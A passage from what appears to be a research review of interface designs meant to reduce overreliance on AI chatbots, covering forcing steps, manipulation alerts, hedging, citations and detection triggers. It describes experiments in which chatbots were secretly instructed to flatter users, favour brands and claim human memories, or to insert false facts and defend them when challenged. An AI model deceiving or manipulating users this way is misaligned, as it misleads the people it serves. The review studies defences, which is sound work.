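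According to the paper's abstract, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. In the detailed results, however, people found the forcing designs more complex, but their average preference was only slightly lower (3.62 out of 5, against 3.78), and the difference was not significant. The trade-off appears mainly as a correlation. People who liked and trusted a design more did worse on the meals the AI got wrong.

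Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. The higher-scoring half liked and trusted the forcing designs significantly less than immediate explanations, but benefited more from them. When the AI was wrong, their share of correct complete decisions rose from 2% to 11%. For the other half, it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. The halves differed much less in choosing which ingredient to remove, with correct answers rising from 8% to 29% in one half and from 9% to 26% in the other. Enjoying effortful thinking seems to have helped mostly with the harder part of the task.

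### Alerts from a second AI

*AI Watchdog*, a paper from August 2026, tested interruptions in conversations with a chatbot that was trying to steer people. Each of 150 Americans had two conversations with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, one to plan a week in Paris and one to research the pros and cons of social media for a work presentation. The chatbot had hidden instructions to use a "dark pattern", a manipulative tactic, at ten fixed turns. It flattered the user, favoured one brand, claimed to have human memories, slipped in a topic the user hadn't asked about, or encouraged something risky. The compliance rate is the share of these turns after which participants followed the chatbot's suggestion.

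#### The detector

A second AI model read every exchange and looked for the five tactics. The researchers had tried nine models that anyone can download and run, because they wanted a monitor that could eventually work on a user's own device. Llama 3.3 did best, matching the script on 92% of 90 test turns. During the experiment, agreement fell to about 80%.

The chatbot did not always follow its hidden instructions, which could explain some of that disagreement. To check, two of the researchers coded 150 turns without seeing the script. Each found a dark pattern in 88% of the turns that should have had one and in 2% of the others, so most of the disagreement came from the detector. Given the detector's error rates, a participant who could see the alerts would have received about 13 in 28 turns, about four of them at turns where the script had no manipulation.

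#### Five groups

An animated dog beside the chat barked when the detector flagged a suspected tactic, and displayed the tactic's name and a question written about that reply. One group could dismiss the alert and continue, while another had to write a response before the conversation would continue. Two other groups received no alerts but read a briefing on the five tactics beforehand, and one of these also wrote an example of a manipulative message. A control group had no help. Each group had 30 people.

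| Group | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Alert that participants could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Alert with a required written response | 63.0% |

The dismissible alert reduced compliance by 18 percentage points, the only significant difference from the control group. The spread of the scores implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 28 points, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The experiment does not establish that alerts work better than briefings, because a gap of about 6 points between groups of 30 could easily be chance.

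The researchers had predicted that the alert with a required response would work best. Compared with the alert alone, the response requirement could plausibly have raised compliance by as much as 20 points or lowered it by about 1. The data therefore don't establish that writing a response did harm, but a worthwhile extra benefit is unlikely in this setting. Participants had to write about 13 responses in a 30 to 40 minute session, and the interface accepted any text, however short. The researchers suggest, though they measured neither effect, that the writing may have competed for the attention people needed to examine the reply, or that people used it to persuade themselves to accept the suggestion.

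#### Less compliance without more awareness

Participants could click a flag beside any message they thought was manipulative. Of the 150 participants, 120 flagged none of the ten scripted turns, and groups flagged between 0.7% and 10.7% of those turns on average. People who saw alerts may have felt no need to flag messages the alerts had already marked. That can't explain their ratings after the session of how present dark patterns had been, on a scale from 1 to 7. The group with dismissible alerts averaged 3.12, slightly below the control group's 3.51, despite having seen about 13 notices of suspected manipulation.

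People seem to have declined more suggestions without concluding that the chatbot was manipulating them. They may have judged each suggestion on its merits, or the interruptions may have made them hesitate over everything, including good advice. The experiment included ordinary choices at turns without manipulation, which could help separate these explanations, but the published compliance rates cover only the manipulated turns. Even at those turns, a suggestion that follows a compliment can be sensible.

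The clearest sign of better judgement comes from one choice between two real hotels. The chatbot described one much more warmly, although it cost more and had lower ratings. Participants could check both facts through a link. Half of the control group chose that hotel, compared with 13% of the group with dismissible alerts (about 15 people versus 4). This is encouraging for someone like Ines, but it was one choice out of ten, and participants were not going to pay for the room.

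*AI Watchdog* did not measure what participants knew about Paris or social media. Participants who trusted AI more after the session had complied more (correlation 0.22), but scores on a test of susceptibility to misinformation were almost unrelated to compliance (−0.07). General skill at spotting dubious claims therefore seems a poor guide to who needs an alert.

### Reflective questions and added friction

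Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of reflective question in AI-assisted writing. They gave 214 people five tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up the minutes of a meeting. Each task came with a plan and a draft that GPT-4o had written. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. Participants judged whether the work was ready, answered their group's question, then judged the work again and wrote feedback.

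One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, from a list or in their own words. Another group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

People who were asked the question about assumptions accepted the smallest share of faulty plans and drafts, which was the measure of overreliance. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that this question reduced overreliance most effectively, but it did not do significantly better than no question. It did significantly better than the what-if question, but people who were asked that question accepted faulty work more often than people who were asked none.

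A further analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, conflicts with the raw accuracy figures. In this analysis, the group asked about assumptions had less than half the odds of an accurate judgement that the group asked no question had (an odds ratio of 0.45), although its raw accuracy was higher. The analysis also finds better accuracy on the tasks with planted errors, where raw accuracy was lower. If the analysis coded accurate judgements as inaccurate, that would explain both reversals, and the question about assumptions would have more than doubled the odds of an accurate judgement. Unless the researchers confirm this, the experiment doesn't settle whether either question is better than none.

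Interviews with 12 other people are more informative about how the questions work. Both questions prompted participants to return to source documents they had skimmed or skipped. One participant found that thinking about assumptions gave them a way to approach an unstructured task, while another said the what-if question "interrupted my thought process".

#### Six frictions in a chatbot

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, measured what such interruptions cost when they occur at every turn. Each of 24 participants wrote eight short paragraphs on general topics, one with an ordinary chatbot, one without AI, and one with each of six altered chatbots:

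- One rejected prompts of fewer than 20 words and kept its reply to about half the length of the prompt.
- One asked users to draft their own response before it replied.
- One blurred its reply unless the user held down four keys at once.
- One showed its reply for only 15 seconds at a time.
- One answered in a single sentence.
- One replied only with questions.

All six altered versions of the chatbot increased workload and writing time. People needed an average of 3.15 minutes with the ordinary chatbot and about 6.5 minutes with the version that required long prompts. All the altered versions took longer on average than writing without AI. But the extra effort made people feel that the writing was more their own.

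The researchers later tested how much people could recall of the paragraphs they had written. The average score was 0.38 out of 1 for paragraphs written with the ordinary chatbot and 0.88 for those written without AI. The version that replied only with questions raised the score by 0.40. Only the version in which people drafted their own response first produced no significant improvement. In that version, the chatbot still gave people fairly complete text that they could adopt after writing their draft. Chen and Gero suggest that people who contribute an idea at the start won't necessarily examine what the AI adds afterwards.

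This is a problem for confirmation steps that ask users to commit to their own answer first. If Ines writes "probably not suitable" and then reads a fluent case for the annuity, her earlier answer protects her only if she compares the two. Feeling that an argument is one's own may have benefits, but it could plausibly also make the argument harder to question. In the experiments with biased writing assistants, people's attitudes moved towards the suggestions they wrote with. Chen and Gero measured neither persuasion nor the accuracy of people's judgements, so their results can't show whether friction makes arguments harder to question in this way.

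Participants also found ways around the frictions. One added repeated letters to prompts to reach the minimum length, and another pasted in text from the chatbot's earlier replies. Requiring a reason would encourage the same behaviour. Ines could copy the sentence about lifetime income into the box, and the interface would record it as her reason.

#### Closer tests of judgement

KAIST's *LLM-box vs Thinking-box* (2026) tested reflective prompts in AI-powered search meant to help people spot false claims. The prompts appear beside individual sentences and are based on a list of common patterns in language model errors. The system doesn't tell users whether a sentence is correct. In a study with 16 people, the prompts significantly improved their ability to filter out distorted claims, though checking line by line took more time and mental effort than reading another model's verdicts. This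 outcome is close to Ines's problem, but 16 people are too few to estimate the size of the benefit well.

*AI Watchdog* cites a 2023 experiment by Danry and colleagues in which feedback phrased as a question helped people tell sound arguments from unsound ones more than causal explanations or no feedback did. Questions may be especially useful for finding flaws in logic, because people can often find these by rereading the argument. The claim about lifetime income is false but not illogical, so Ines could reread it many times without discovering the error.

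Forcing also fails in some expert fields. In a study of psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence (n = 373), which *AI Watchdog* also cites, three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. Each meal in the original experiment had one ingredient with far more carbohydrate than the rest, so a person who stopped to look had a good chance of finding it. Future violence is much less certain, and pausing may give people little new information about it.

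### Hiding content behind a click

Researchers have tested the most restrictive form in experiments with web search. In 2021, Alisa Rieger and colleagues had people search for information on debated topics. They hid some results behind a warning about confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, but people could click to see them. For some participants, they hid results that agreed with the participant's own view, and for others they hid results at random. Both kinds of hiding changed what people clicked on, and hiding the results people agreed with led them to open fewer of those results.

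When an interface both warns people about results that confirm their views and hides those results, people may open fewer of them because the warning made them think about their bias, or just because opening them takes an extra click. To separate these explanations, Rieger and colleagues ran a follow-up study in which some people saw the warning but the results weren't hidden. They concluded that hiding results risks manipulating people's behaviour instead of guiding it. Warnings alone encouraged people to choose for themselves to open fewer of the results that confirmed their views. A fall in clicks therefore doesn't prove that an interface designed to protect people's reasoning led them to reason.

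The search experiments also differ from an adaptive chatbot because they hid results that agreed with the user's opinion. Ines has no opinion about annuities, so there would be no such results to hide from her. An interface could instead hide every recommendation from users it took for novices, but that would hide good advice along with bad. The experiments measured how people dealt with search results, and clicking on fewer agreeable pages doesn't necessarily make people's beliefs more accurate.

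### Habituation to repeated prompts

Habituation is a decline in response to something a person encounters repeatedly. Most chatbot experiments last one session, so the best evidence on how quickly people stop noticing alerts comes from computer security, where warnings about unsafe websites and app permissions have been common for years.

Anthony Vance and colleagues used brain scans and eye tracking in 2018 to follow people's attention to security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell as the warnings were repeated and recovered only partly overnight. In a three-week field experiment, people also became less likely to heed warnings about phone apps' permission requests. Attention and compliance both declined more slowly when the warnings kept changing in appearance.

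The timing of an alert also matters. *AI Watchdog* cites brain-imaging research in which people tended to disregard a message that interrupted a task, but did so much less when the same message came at a quieter moment. For Ines, an alert might work better after she has finished reading an answer than halfway through it. The paper also cites another security study, in which designs that temporarily blocked a risky action made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision.

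An alert can also lose its effect if most alerts are false alarms, because ignoring them is then sensible. Changing the alert's colour won't fix this. In the experiment, more than a third of the chatbot's replies were manipulative by design, and the dog barked at nearly half of all replies. Ordinary conversations would contain fewer planned tactics, so a larger share of the alerts would be mistaken. For the group with dismissible alerts, the detector caught about 87% of manipulative replies and wrongly reacted to about 23% of the others. If it performed the same way when only one reply in 20 was manipulative, then in 1,000 replies it would catch about 44 of the 50 manipulative ones and wrongly react to about 219 of the other 950. Five out of six alerts would be false.

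The fall in compliance in the experiment is therefore weak evidence of the effect after a month of daily use. Requiring a response may stop people from dismissing an alert without looking at it, but they can still learn to type whatever makes it go away. Longer trials would need to record whether people keep answering and whether their answers still relate to the chatbot's claim.

### When users have little knowledge to draw on

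Cognitive forcing was well suited to doctors. Buçinca and colleagues note that diagnostic errors often come from bias or from combining information badly, rather than from a lack of knowledge. A pause gives a doctor time to recall knowledge that they overlooked because of a first impression. Ines has little relevant knowledge to recall.

In the meal experiment, on meals that the AI got wrong, people without AI removed the right ingredient 49% of the time and got both choices right 18% of the time. Compared with immediate explanations, forcing raised accuracy by 19 points for removing the right ingredient and by 6 points for getting both choices right. In both cases, it recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people had lost by using the AI. If that pattern holds more widely, forcing can bring people closer to their own ability, which helps less when their ability is low. The two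 choices also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Extra doubt can leave a novice worse off if the chatbot is usually right. Suppose that 90 of its 100 answers to yes-or-no questions are accurate, and that pauses make Ines reject some answers she would otherwise have accepted and believe the opposite. She would end up with more true beliefs only if she were more than nine times as likely to reject an inaccurate answer as an accurate one. With an AI that is wrong a quarter of the time, as in the meal experiment, the threshold would be three times. This calculation treats all mistakes as equal, but one false belief about a pension could do more harm than several missed facts. If a pause led her to look something up instead of rejecting it, she would lose only time.

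The task Ines is given during the pause therefore matters more than the pause's length. If the question is "Why do you accept this answer?", she may just repeat the chatbot's reasons. A question such as "What will you live on when the ten years are up?" hints that the income stops, and she can answer it from her own circumstances. In the writing experiment, people didn't need to know the subject beforehand, because they had the source documents in front of them and the questions gave them a reason to consult them. A confirmation step could similarly require Ines to find the length of the term in the provider's document, provided that the interface shows her the document.

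None of this shows that novices benefit less. Neither Buçinca and colleagues nor Ghosh and colleagues nor *AI Watchdog* measured topic knowledge, and need for cognition is a different trait. Researchers could find out by testing people's knowledge of annuities, then randomly assigning them to a chatbot with or without a confirmation step, with both versions making some accurate and some inaccurate claims. If the step raises discernment only among people who did well on the test, an interface that shows it only to novices would withhold it from the people it helps.

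## Showing evidence, sources and uncertainty more prominently

Foregrounded evidence can show Ines what happens to an annuity's income when the term ends, which a pause can't do. The experiments below test only foregrounded evidence, and none of them used an estimate of topic knowledge to decide who saw it. But several used questions that hardly anyone could answer unaided, so their participants resemble the people an adaptive interface is meant for.

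### Four things an interface can bring forward

| What Ines sees | How it could improve her judgement | How it could make a false claim more convincing |
|---|---|---|
| Citation: a link to the provider's website | She can open the page and check the claim | The link looks like proof, so she doesn't open it |
| Supporting passage: the sentence in the provider's terms about how long payments last | She can compare the claim with the text on the same screen | A passage about a different product seems to confirm the claim |
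| Uncertainty: a note that the chatbot may be wrong about lifetime income | She knows which claim to check | She assumes that every claim without a note is certain |
| Counter-evidence: a statement that fixed-term annuities, unlike lifetime ones, stop paying | She learns of an objection she couldn't have thought of herself | A weak objection makes the claim look well tested |

The risks in the last column are serious because facts and detail make an AI more persuasive, as the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues showed. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) cites research on conspiracy beliefs in which conversations with a chatbot lost their effect when it had to persuade without factual counter-evidence. Adding facts to an answer therefore improves discernment only if it raises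 belief in true claims more than in false ones.

### Where citations appear

In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, 394 Americans each questioned a chatbot about one of three controversial issues, such as universal health care, and then wrote a short essay. One group saw no sources. The others saw the same source details (title, website and a short extract) in one of four places: a list that opened with a click, a card that popped up over a citation, a footer below each answer, or a sidebar aligned with the relevant sentence.

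People moved the cursor over the always-visible cards an average of 26.7 times in the footer and 24.0 times in the sidebar, compared with 3.8 times for the list and 5.2 for the pop-up cards. Some of these movements may have been accidental, since the visible cards were in the cursor's way. Most participants never clicked through to a source, and average clicks per person ranged from 0.32 with the pop-up cards to 0.85 with the list.

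In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, the sidebar was the only layout that significantly increased agreement with the proposition under discussion, compared with no sources (β = 1.89, p < 0.05). The paper suggests that a persistent display next to the text may make an answer more persuasive, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret. The statistical model lets each layout's effect vary with the number of citations, so unless the researchers rescaled that number, 1.89 is the estimate for a conversation with no citations, where the sidebar would be empty. Taken at face value, the model's estimate for a conversation with 20 citations is about 0.7. The researchers also compared four layouts on three measures of change, which makes a chance result more likely, and they did not report which side the chatbot's answers favoured. The finding is a good reason to test a sidebar before using it as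 a safeguard, but it doesn't establish that sidebars make people believe false claims.

The same model suggests that people who saw a footer or sidebar with few citations reported learning less than people who saw no sources. The estimated effect on reported learning becomes positive only at about 26 citations for the footer and 24 for the sidebar. The study did not test what participants had actually learned.

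### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of explanations and sources separately for right and wrong answers. They gave 308 Americans eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. In a pilot study, fewer than half of the people had answered these questions correctly, which is worse than guessing. A fictional AI answered each question and got half of them wrong. Its answers appeared alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with links to three sources, or with both.

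| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right (%) | Agreed when it was wrong (%) | Discernment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 68.2 | 5.2 |
| Both | 79.9 | 76.9 | 3.0 |

Discernment is negative in the first row because people found the wrong answers to these questions more plausible than the right ones. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. As a safeguard should, sources increased agreement with right answers by 6.2 points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10.0, a statistically significant contrast (p = 0.002). But people who saw only sources were right in just 53% of cases, barely better than chance. When the AI was wrong, sources also made people more confident in their final answer (5.43 out of 7, against 4.92 without sources).

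The links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages. Worse sources might not have helped. According to *Just Checking* (2025), a blog post about searching with AI, Li and Aral found that even incorrect or invented citations increase trust.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When the AI was wrong, even people who opened a link gave the right answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw links but didn't open any, and 19.5% when there were no links.

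People opened a link for a quarter of the wrong answers that came with sources. If reading the sources explains the whole gap between 37.0% and 19.5%, it corrected about four in every hundred of these wrong answers. This estimate is rough because people chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful anyway.

People agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7% of the time) than when it didn't (83.3%), and they didn't have to click on anything to see the contradiction. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, the one about Brazil answered "yes" but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is roughly half. With only three such questions, other differences between the questions could account for some of the gap.

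This result is promising for novices because noticing a contradiction often requires only careful reading. If the chatbot tells Ines that her income lasts for life and later that payments stop after ten years, she can see that one statement must be wrong without knowing anything about annuities. An interface could show her the two sentences side by side. But this can't help if the chatbot repeats the same error throughout.

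### Expressing uncertainty in words

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, tested AI answers that expressed doubt. In it, 404 Americans answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, with web search allowed. One group had no AI, and the others saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong. In one of the groups with AI, half of the answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and in another, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but".

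First-person hedging reduced agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedging had smaller effects (77.6% agreement and 67.9% accuracy), neither significant. People who answered without AI were right 74.2% of the time. A further analysis separated questions the AI answered correctly from those it got wrong.

| Group and type of answer | People right when AI was right (%) | People right when AI was wrong (%) |
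|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9 | 64.7 |
| AI, never hedged | 88.5 | 33.0 |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2 | 43.6 |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2 | 52.0 |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8 | 32.8 |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1 | 48.0 |

The first-person group did better on the AI's wrong answers even when those answers contained no hedge (43.6% against 33.0%). These figures come from separate statistical models, so the comparison is rough. Seeing doubt in some answers may have made people more careful with all of them, in which case part of the effect resembles that of a general warning.

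The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so they gave no information about which answers were wrong. In the first-person group, a hedge raised accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 when the AI was right. On those figures, hedging improves accuracy overall if more than about 26% of the hedged answers are wrong. A chatbot that is right nine times out of ten would therefore lower users' accuracy by hedging at random, but could raise it by hedging mainly where it is likely to be wrong. The figures are uncertain, and the threshold would differ for other questions.

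Showing uncertainty may help novices mainly by getting them to look for information elsewhere. People without AI searched the web for about 93% of their answers, compared with 19% for those who saw unhedged AI answers. In the first-person group, people searched more often after hedged answers (34%) than after unhedged ones (23%). Most people couldn't have answered these medical questions from memory, but those who searched without seeing an AI answer did fairly well.

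Later research confirms that hedging reduces persuasion, but not that it always improves accuracy. In Wu and colleagues' 2025 experiment, where the AI was always right about the facts, people learned less when it hedged. Expressions of doubt can also make a speaker seem more honest, and Kim and colleagues warn that someone could use them to make false claims more persuasive. A few of their participants thought the system hedged to appear human or thoughtful.

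### Marking or removing doubtful passages

Ines can't tell from a hedge at the start of an answer which statements to doubt. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) tested more precise methods with 148 employees of one company. Each participant read four AI-written biographies of obscure people, then judged whether one statement about each person was correct. About 43% of the facts in the biographies were false, and participants could open each person's Wikipedia page.

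| What happened to the text | Correct judgements (%) |
|---|---|
| Left unmarked | 78 |
| False facts highlighted in orange | 66 |
| True facts highlighted in blue | 78 |
| False facts removed, with a mark showing the gap | 86 |
| False facts replaced with vaguer, correct wording | 90 |

Removing false facts or making them vaguer worked significantly better than highlighting them. None of the methods did significantly better or worse than leaving the text unmarked, but each group had only about 30 people, so the experiment could have missed sizeable effects.

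The poor result for orange highlighting is surprising because human checkers had labelled the facts, so a participant who rejected everything in orange and accepted the rest would have been right nearly every time. People in this group opened Wikipedia in 37% of tasks, compared with 58% for those who read unmarked text. The researchers found no significant effect of the methods on link use, but the figures are consistent with some people relying on the highlighting instead of checking, without being sure what it meant.

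This test also favoured removal, since participants could reject a false statement that had been removed from the biography just because they hadn't read it there. The results therefore show that people are less likely to accept an error they haven't seen, not that they became better at recognising errors.

Hiding errors may still be best for Ines if the system can reliably identify the false claim about lifetime income. Participants in this experiment had almost no prior knowledge (they rated their familiarity with the people at 1.05 out of 5), and hiding the errors didn't require any. But an automatic fact-checker will make mistakes that the human labels in this experiment mostly avoided. If it deletes a true sentence about penalties for early withdrawal, Ines may never hear of them. If it misses the false claim, she may trust that claim more because she can see that the text around it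 was checked. Average trust in the AI was 3.87 out of 5 with either method of hiding errors, compared with 3.22 for unmarked text.

### Tools for checking an answer

Ines could press a button that checks the answer for her instead of judging a source herself. Liao and Sundar tested this in *Chat but Verify* with 477 people who thought they were trying out a new health assistant. Each person sent it one prompt and received false information, such as a claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The assistant's style was either more or less conversational. Participants saw either no verification feature, a small warning icon, an optional button for checking whether evidence supported the answer, or a button they had to press before continuing.

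*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), a Penn State University article, reports on a study in which people trusted false information more when the chatbot's style was more conversational. Nearly half of the participants who had the option to verify the information used it. Those who checked trusted the assistant less and were less likely to accept the false claims, but the verification icon alone was not enough.

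If the four groups were about the same size, fewer than 60 people used the optional button. These people may already have differed from the rest, since someone who doubts that ginger works better than chemotherapy has more reason to check. The difference between people who checked and people who didn't therefore probably overstates the effect the button would have on everyone. Because every answer was false, the experiment could measure reductions in trust but not whether people became better at telling true answers from false ones.

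In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most diverse plant life after Brazil. Each question appeared with a chatbot's answer, which was right half of the time, and a web search button below it. People could also consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

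Overreliance persisted despite these tools. Some participants checked answers whatever the context, and others trusted the chatbot by default. Whether they checked depended more on their existing attitudes, such as their general trust in chatbots, than on the properties of the answer. The people who most need to check may therefore be the least inclined to use optional tools. A warm style with emojis also led people to agree more often with wrong answers.

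Participants who consulted a second AI were more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search were not. This may be partly because Yazan and colleagues used the most common misleading answers in search results as the chatbot's wrong answers, so someone who checked with a search engine could easily find the same mistake. Participants also chose their own sources, so the result doesn't establish that a second AI is a better check. Agreement between two chatbots is also weak evidence if both rely on the same misleading page.

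Search can also make matters worse. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which searching online made people 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading news articles as true. People with low digital literacy were especially likely to find unreliable results. Sending Ines to a search engine protects her only if she finds a reliable page and recognises that it is reliable.

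### Correct beliefs without lasting skill

Foregrounded evidence would be more valuable if it taught people to judge later claims for themselves. Rani and colleagues tested something similar with a chatbot that provided counter-evidence. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news headlines with images were real or fake, discussed them with the chatbot, and judged them again. The chatbot searched the web, checked the images for signs of manipulation and argued for the correct verdict. Participants then judged new items without help.

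People were right 21.3 percentage points more often after discussing an item with the chatbot than before. When someone's first judgement was wrong, they changed it in 81% of conversations. But the researchers had already removed the items that the chatbot misclassified, so this was close to a best case. Participants gained by following the chatbot, and the experiment couldn't show whether they would have resisted it if it had been wrong.

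The improvement did not carry over to new items. Accuracy without help, measured straight after the conversations, was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in the first session. People became worse at recognising fake items in particular. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell by 6.8 points over the same period, but this drop was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7).

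These figures are no evidence that people learned to detect fake news, but they don't establish that the chatbot made them worse at it. No group did the same tasks without AI, so boredom, tiredness or harder items in later weeks could have caused the decline. The sharper fall at the end of sessions is consistent with either tiredness or dependence on the chatbot.

An exploratory analysis found that people whose conversations contained more guiding questions were better at spotting fakes before they received help (r = 0.46). People whose chatbot gave away the answer at the start were worse (r = −0.31). Guiding questions may teach people more than being given the answer does, but the chatbot may also have responded differently to people who were already good at the task. Ines may still need the evidence the tenth time she asks about annuities, so an interface that adapts to her knowledge shouldn't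 withdraw it merely because she has used it often.

### Users who can't judge a source or never open it

Novices may also have less reason to check. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, an interview study by a news and technology research centre, found that people tend to check a chatbot's answer when it contradicts their assumptions or when the stakes are high. A retired actuary would notice the false claim about fixed-term annuities immediately, but Ines has no assumptions for it to contradict. The stakes could still prompt her to check, but the interviewees also took linked sources as an assurance of accuracy. If an interface adds a link to the claim, she might therefore trust the claim without opening the link.

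If she does open it, she has to decide whether the page is reliable and whether it supports the claim. A comparison website that earns commission may look more helpful to her than the provider's dense terms. Labelling each source, for example as "the provider's contract" or "a website that earns commission on sales", would help her judge its reliability. A page about lifetime annuities may also seem to confirm what the chatbot told her about fixed-term ones. To check whether a page supports the claim, she needs to see the exact passage, with the type of product clearly visible.

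Most participants in the experiments on sources, hedging and hidden errors lacked the relevant facts, so these experiments provide more evidence about novices than those on warnings and pauses. But the missing facts were isolated ones, such as the population of Brazil, and participants could mostly understand a page that contained them. Ines also has to understand terms such as "guaranteed maturity amount", so sources could be less useful to her than to those participants, even if she opens them just as often.

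It is also unknown whether evidence helps novices more than experts. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* measured prior knowledge but used it only to adjust its estimates, and the experiments with obscure questions had too few knowledgeable participants to compare the two groups. Experts might gain more from a link because they can judge the page quickly, while novices might gain more from a passage that states the missing fact. If so, the interface should adapt both the kind and the amount of evidence to the user's knowledge.

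For Ines, the most promising option is to show the relevant sentence of the provider's terms next to the claim, in plain words and without a click. The experiments didn't compare such a passage with a link alone, so this is an inference from the findings that people rarely open links and that contradictions helped them. Whatever selects the passage also has a great deal of power. If the chatbot that made the false claim also chooses the evidence, it can pick a sentence about guaranteed payments and leave out the one that limits them to ten years. A separate system should therefore select the passage, after searching the contract for evidence against the claim as well as for it.

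## Deciding who sees an intervention, and whether targeting helps

An interface could show everyone the sentence in the provider's terms that contradicts the chatbot, or show it only to people who, like Ines, seem to know little about annuities. The trigger determines who sees it, and the experiments on warnings, pauses and evidence mostly did not test that choice.

### Four triggers

| Trigger | What the system has to detect | Weakness |
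|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Nothing | Interrupts people who need no help |
| Low estimated knowledge | What the user knows about the topic | Misses novices who sound knowledgeable |
| Steering by the AI | Manipulative or one-sided replies | Misses honest mistakes |
| Signs of overreliance | Acceptance of answers without checking | Misses people who read carefully but can't spot the error |

An interface that shows every user the same intervention needs no detector. Orchinik and Rand tested a general warning of this kind, and it reduced political persuasion. Salvi and colleagues gave a warning and labels to every shopper in one group, but these had no clear effect. Such an interface can still interrupt users rarely. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) proposes extra clicks or disclaimers at critical decision points, which for Ines would mean when she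 asks for a quotation, not after every reply.

An intervention that appears when the chatbot steers the user, like the barking dog in *AI Watchdog*, doesn't require an estimate of what the user knows. But it would miss a false claim made in a neutral tone.

Detection errors may also do more harm than showing a few unnecessary alerts. *From TikTok to Telegram* (Hartwig, Biselli and colleagues, 2026) tested five defences against misinformation on 1,004 people, in versions with and without errors. People rated false posts as significantly less accurate when the posts carried a fact-check or a list of warning signs, but only in the error-free versions. This is a concern for any system that judges content, but it may apply less to estimates of what a user knows, because "this answer may be wrong" is still true when an actuary sees it by mistake.

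Targeted warnings may also mislead people who don't see them. Hartwig, Biselli and colleagues describe the "implied truth effect", in which warnings on some false content make content without a warning seem more accurate. If Ines knows that her interface warns people who need it, and it wrongly classifies her as an expert, she may take the missing warning as a sign that the content is accurate.

### Behaviour that signals overreliance

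Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of overreliance in records of clicks, scrolling, typing and copying. Their 77 participants used GPT-4 to rank items by usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarise a scientific article, and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers instructed the model to include false information, such as wrong admission prices, and to defend it when challenged. They measured overreliance in the ranking task by how much worse people did with the AI than without it, and in the other two by how much of the false information people kept.

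A program then sorted segments of 10 to 60 seconds into groups of similar behaviour. It found 154 groups, of which 54 passed the researchers' reliability checks and 18 had significantly high or low overreliance. Liu and colleagues describe five patterns and propose a response to each.

| Pattern | People who overrelied more | People who overrelied less | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Pasted 5–6 times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Pasted 1–3 times, sometimes editing the text | Highlight pasted names and numbers and retrieve evidence on them |
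| Reading the task | Did not show this pattern | Read the task closely at the start | Ask the user to confirm a short statement of the goals |
| Consulting the AI | Went back to its answer for each item | Read its answer, then ranked the items alone | Help the user organise their questions in advance |
| Editing | Scrolled quickly and moved long blocks of text | Made small, precise changes | Split pasted text into pieces to check |
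| Hesitating | Paused, wrote follow-up questions, then accepted the answer | Did not show this pattern | Suggest other sources, or reply with questions |

The last pattern came from only nine people, but it matters for persuasion because someone who pauses and asks follow-up questions looks careful. One participant raised their disagreements with the AI and reported that "it convinced me". The model had been instructed to defend its answer, so it met each challenge with another argument for the false answer. GPT-4 responded in much the same way to the consultants who tried to check it. An interface that treated follow-up questions as a sign of scrutiny would not help such people.

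Nobody has tested these patterns as triggers, and Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a predictive model. Each segment is labelled with the person's score for the whole task, so the behaviour in it may be unrelated to the error. Participants had 15 minutes per task, and some may have copied text because they were short of time. An expert who pastes a paragraph she knows to be right also produces the same record as a novice who can't judge it. Ines might paste nothing and instead read the recommendation and click for a quotation, which would give this kind of detector little data.

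#### Testing users with a wrong answer

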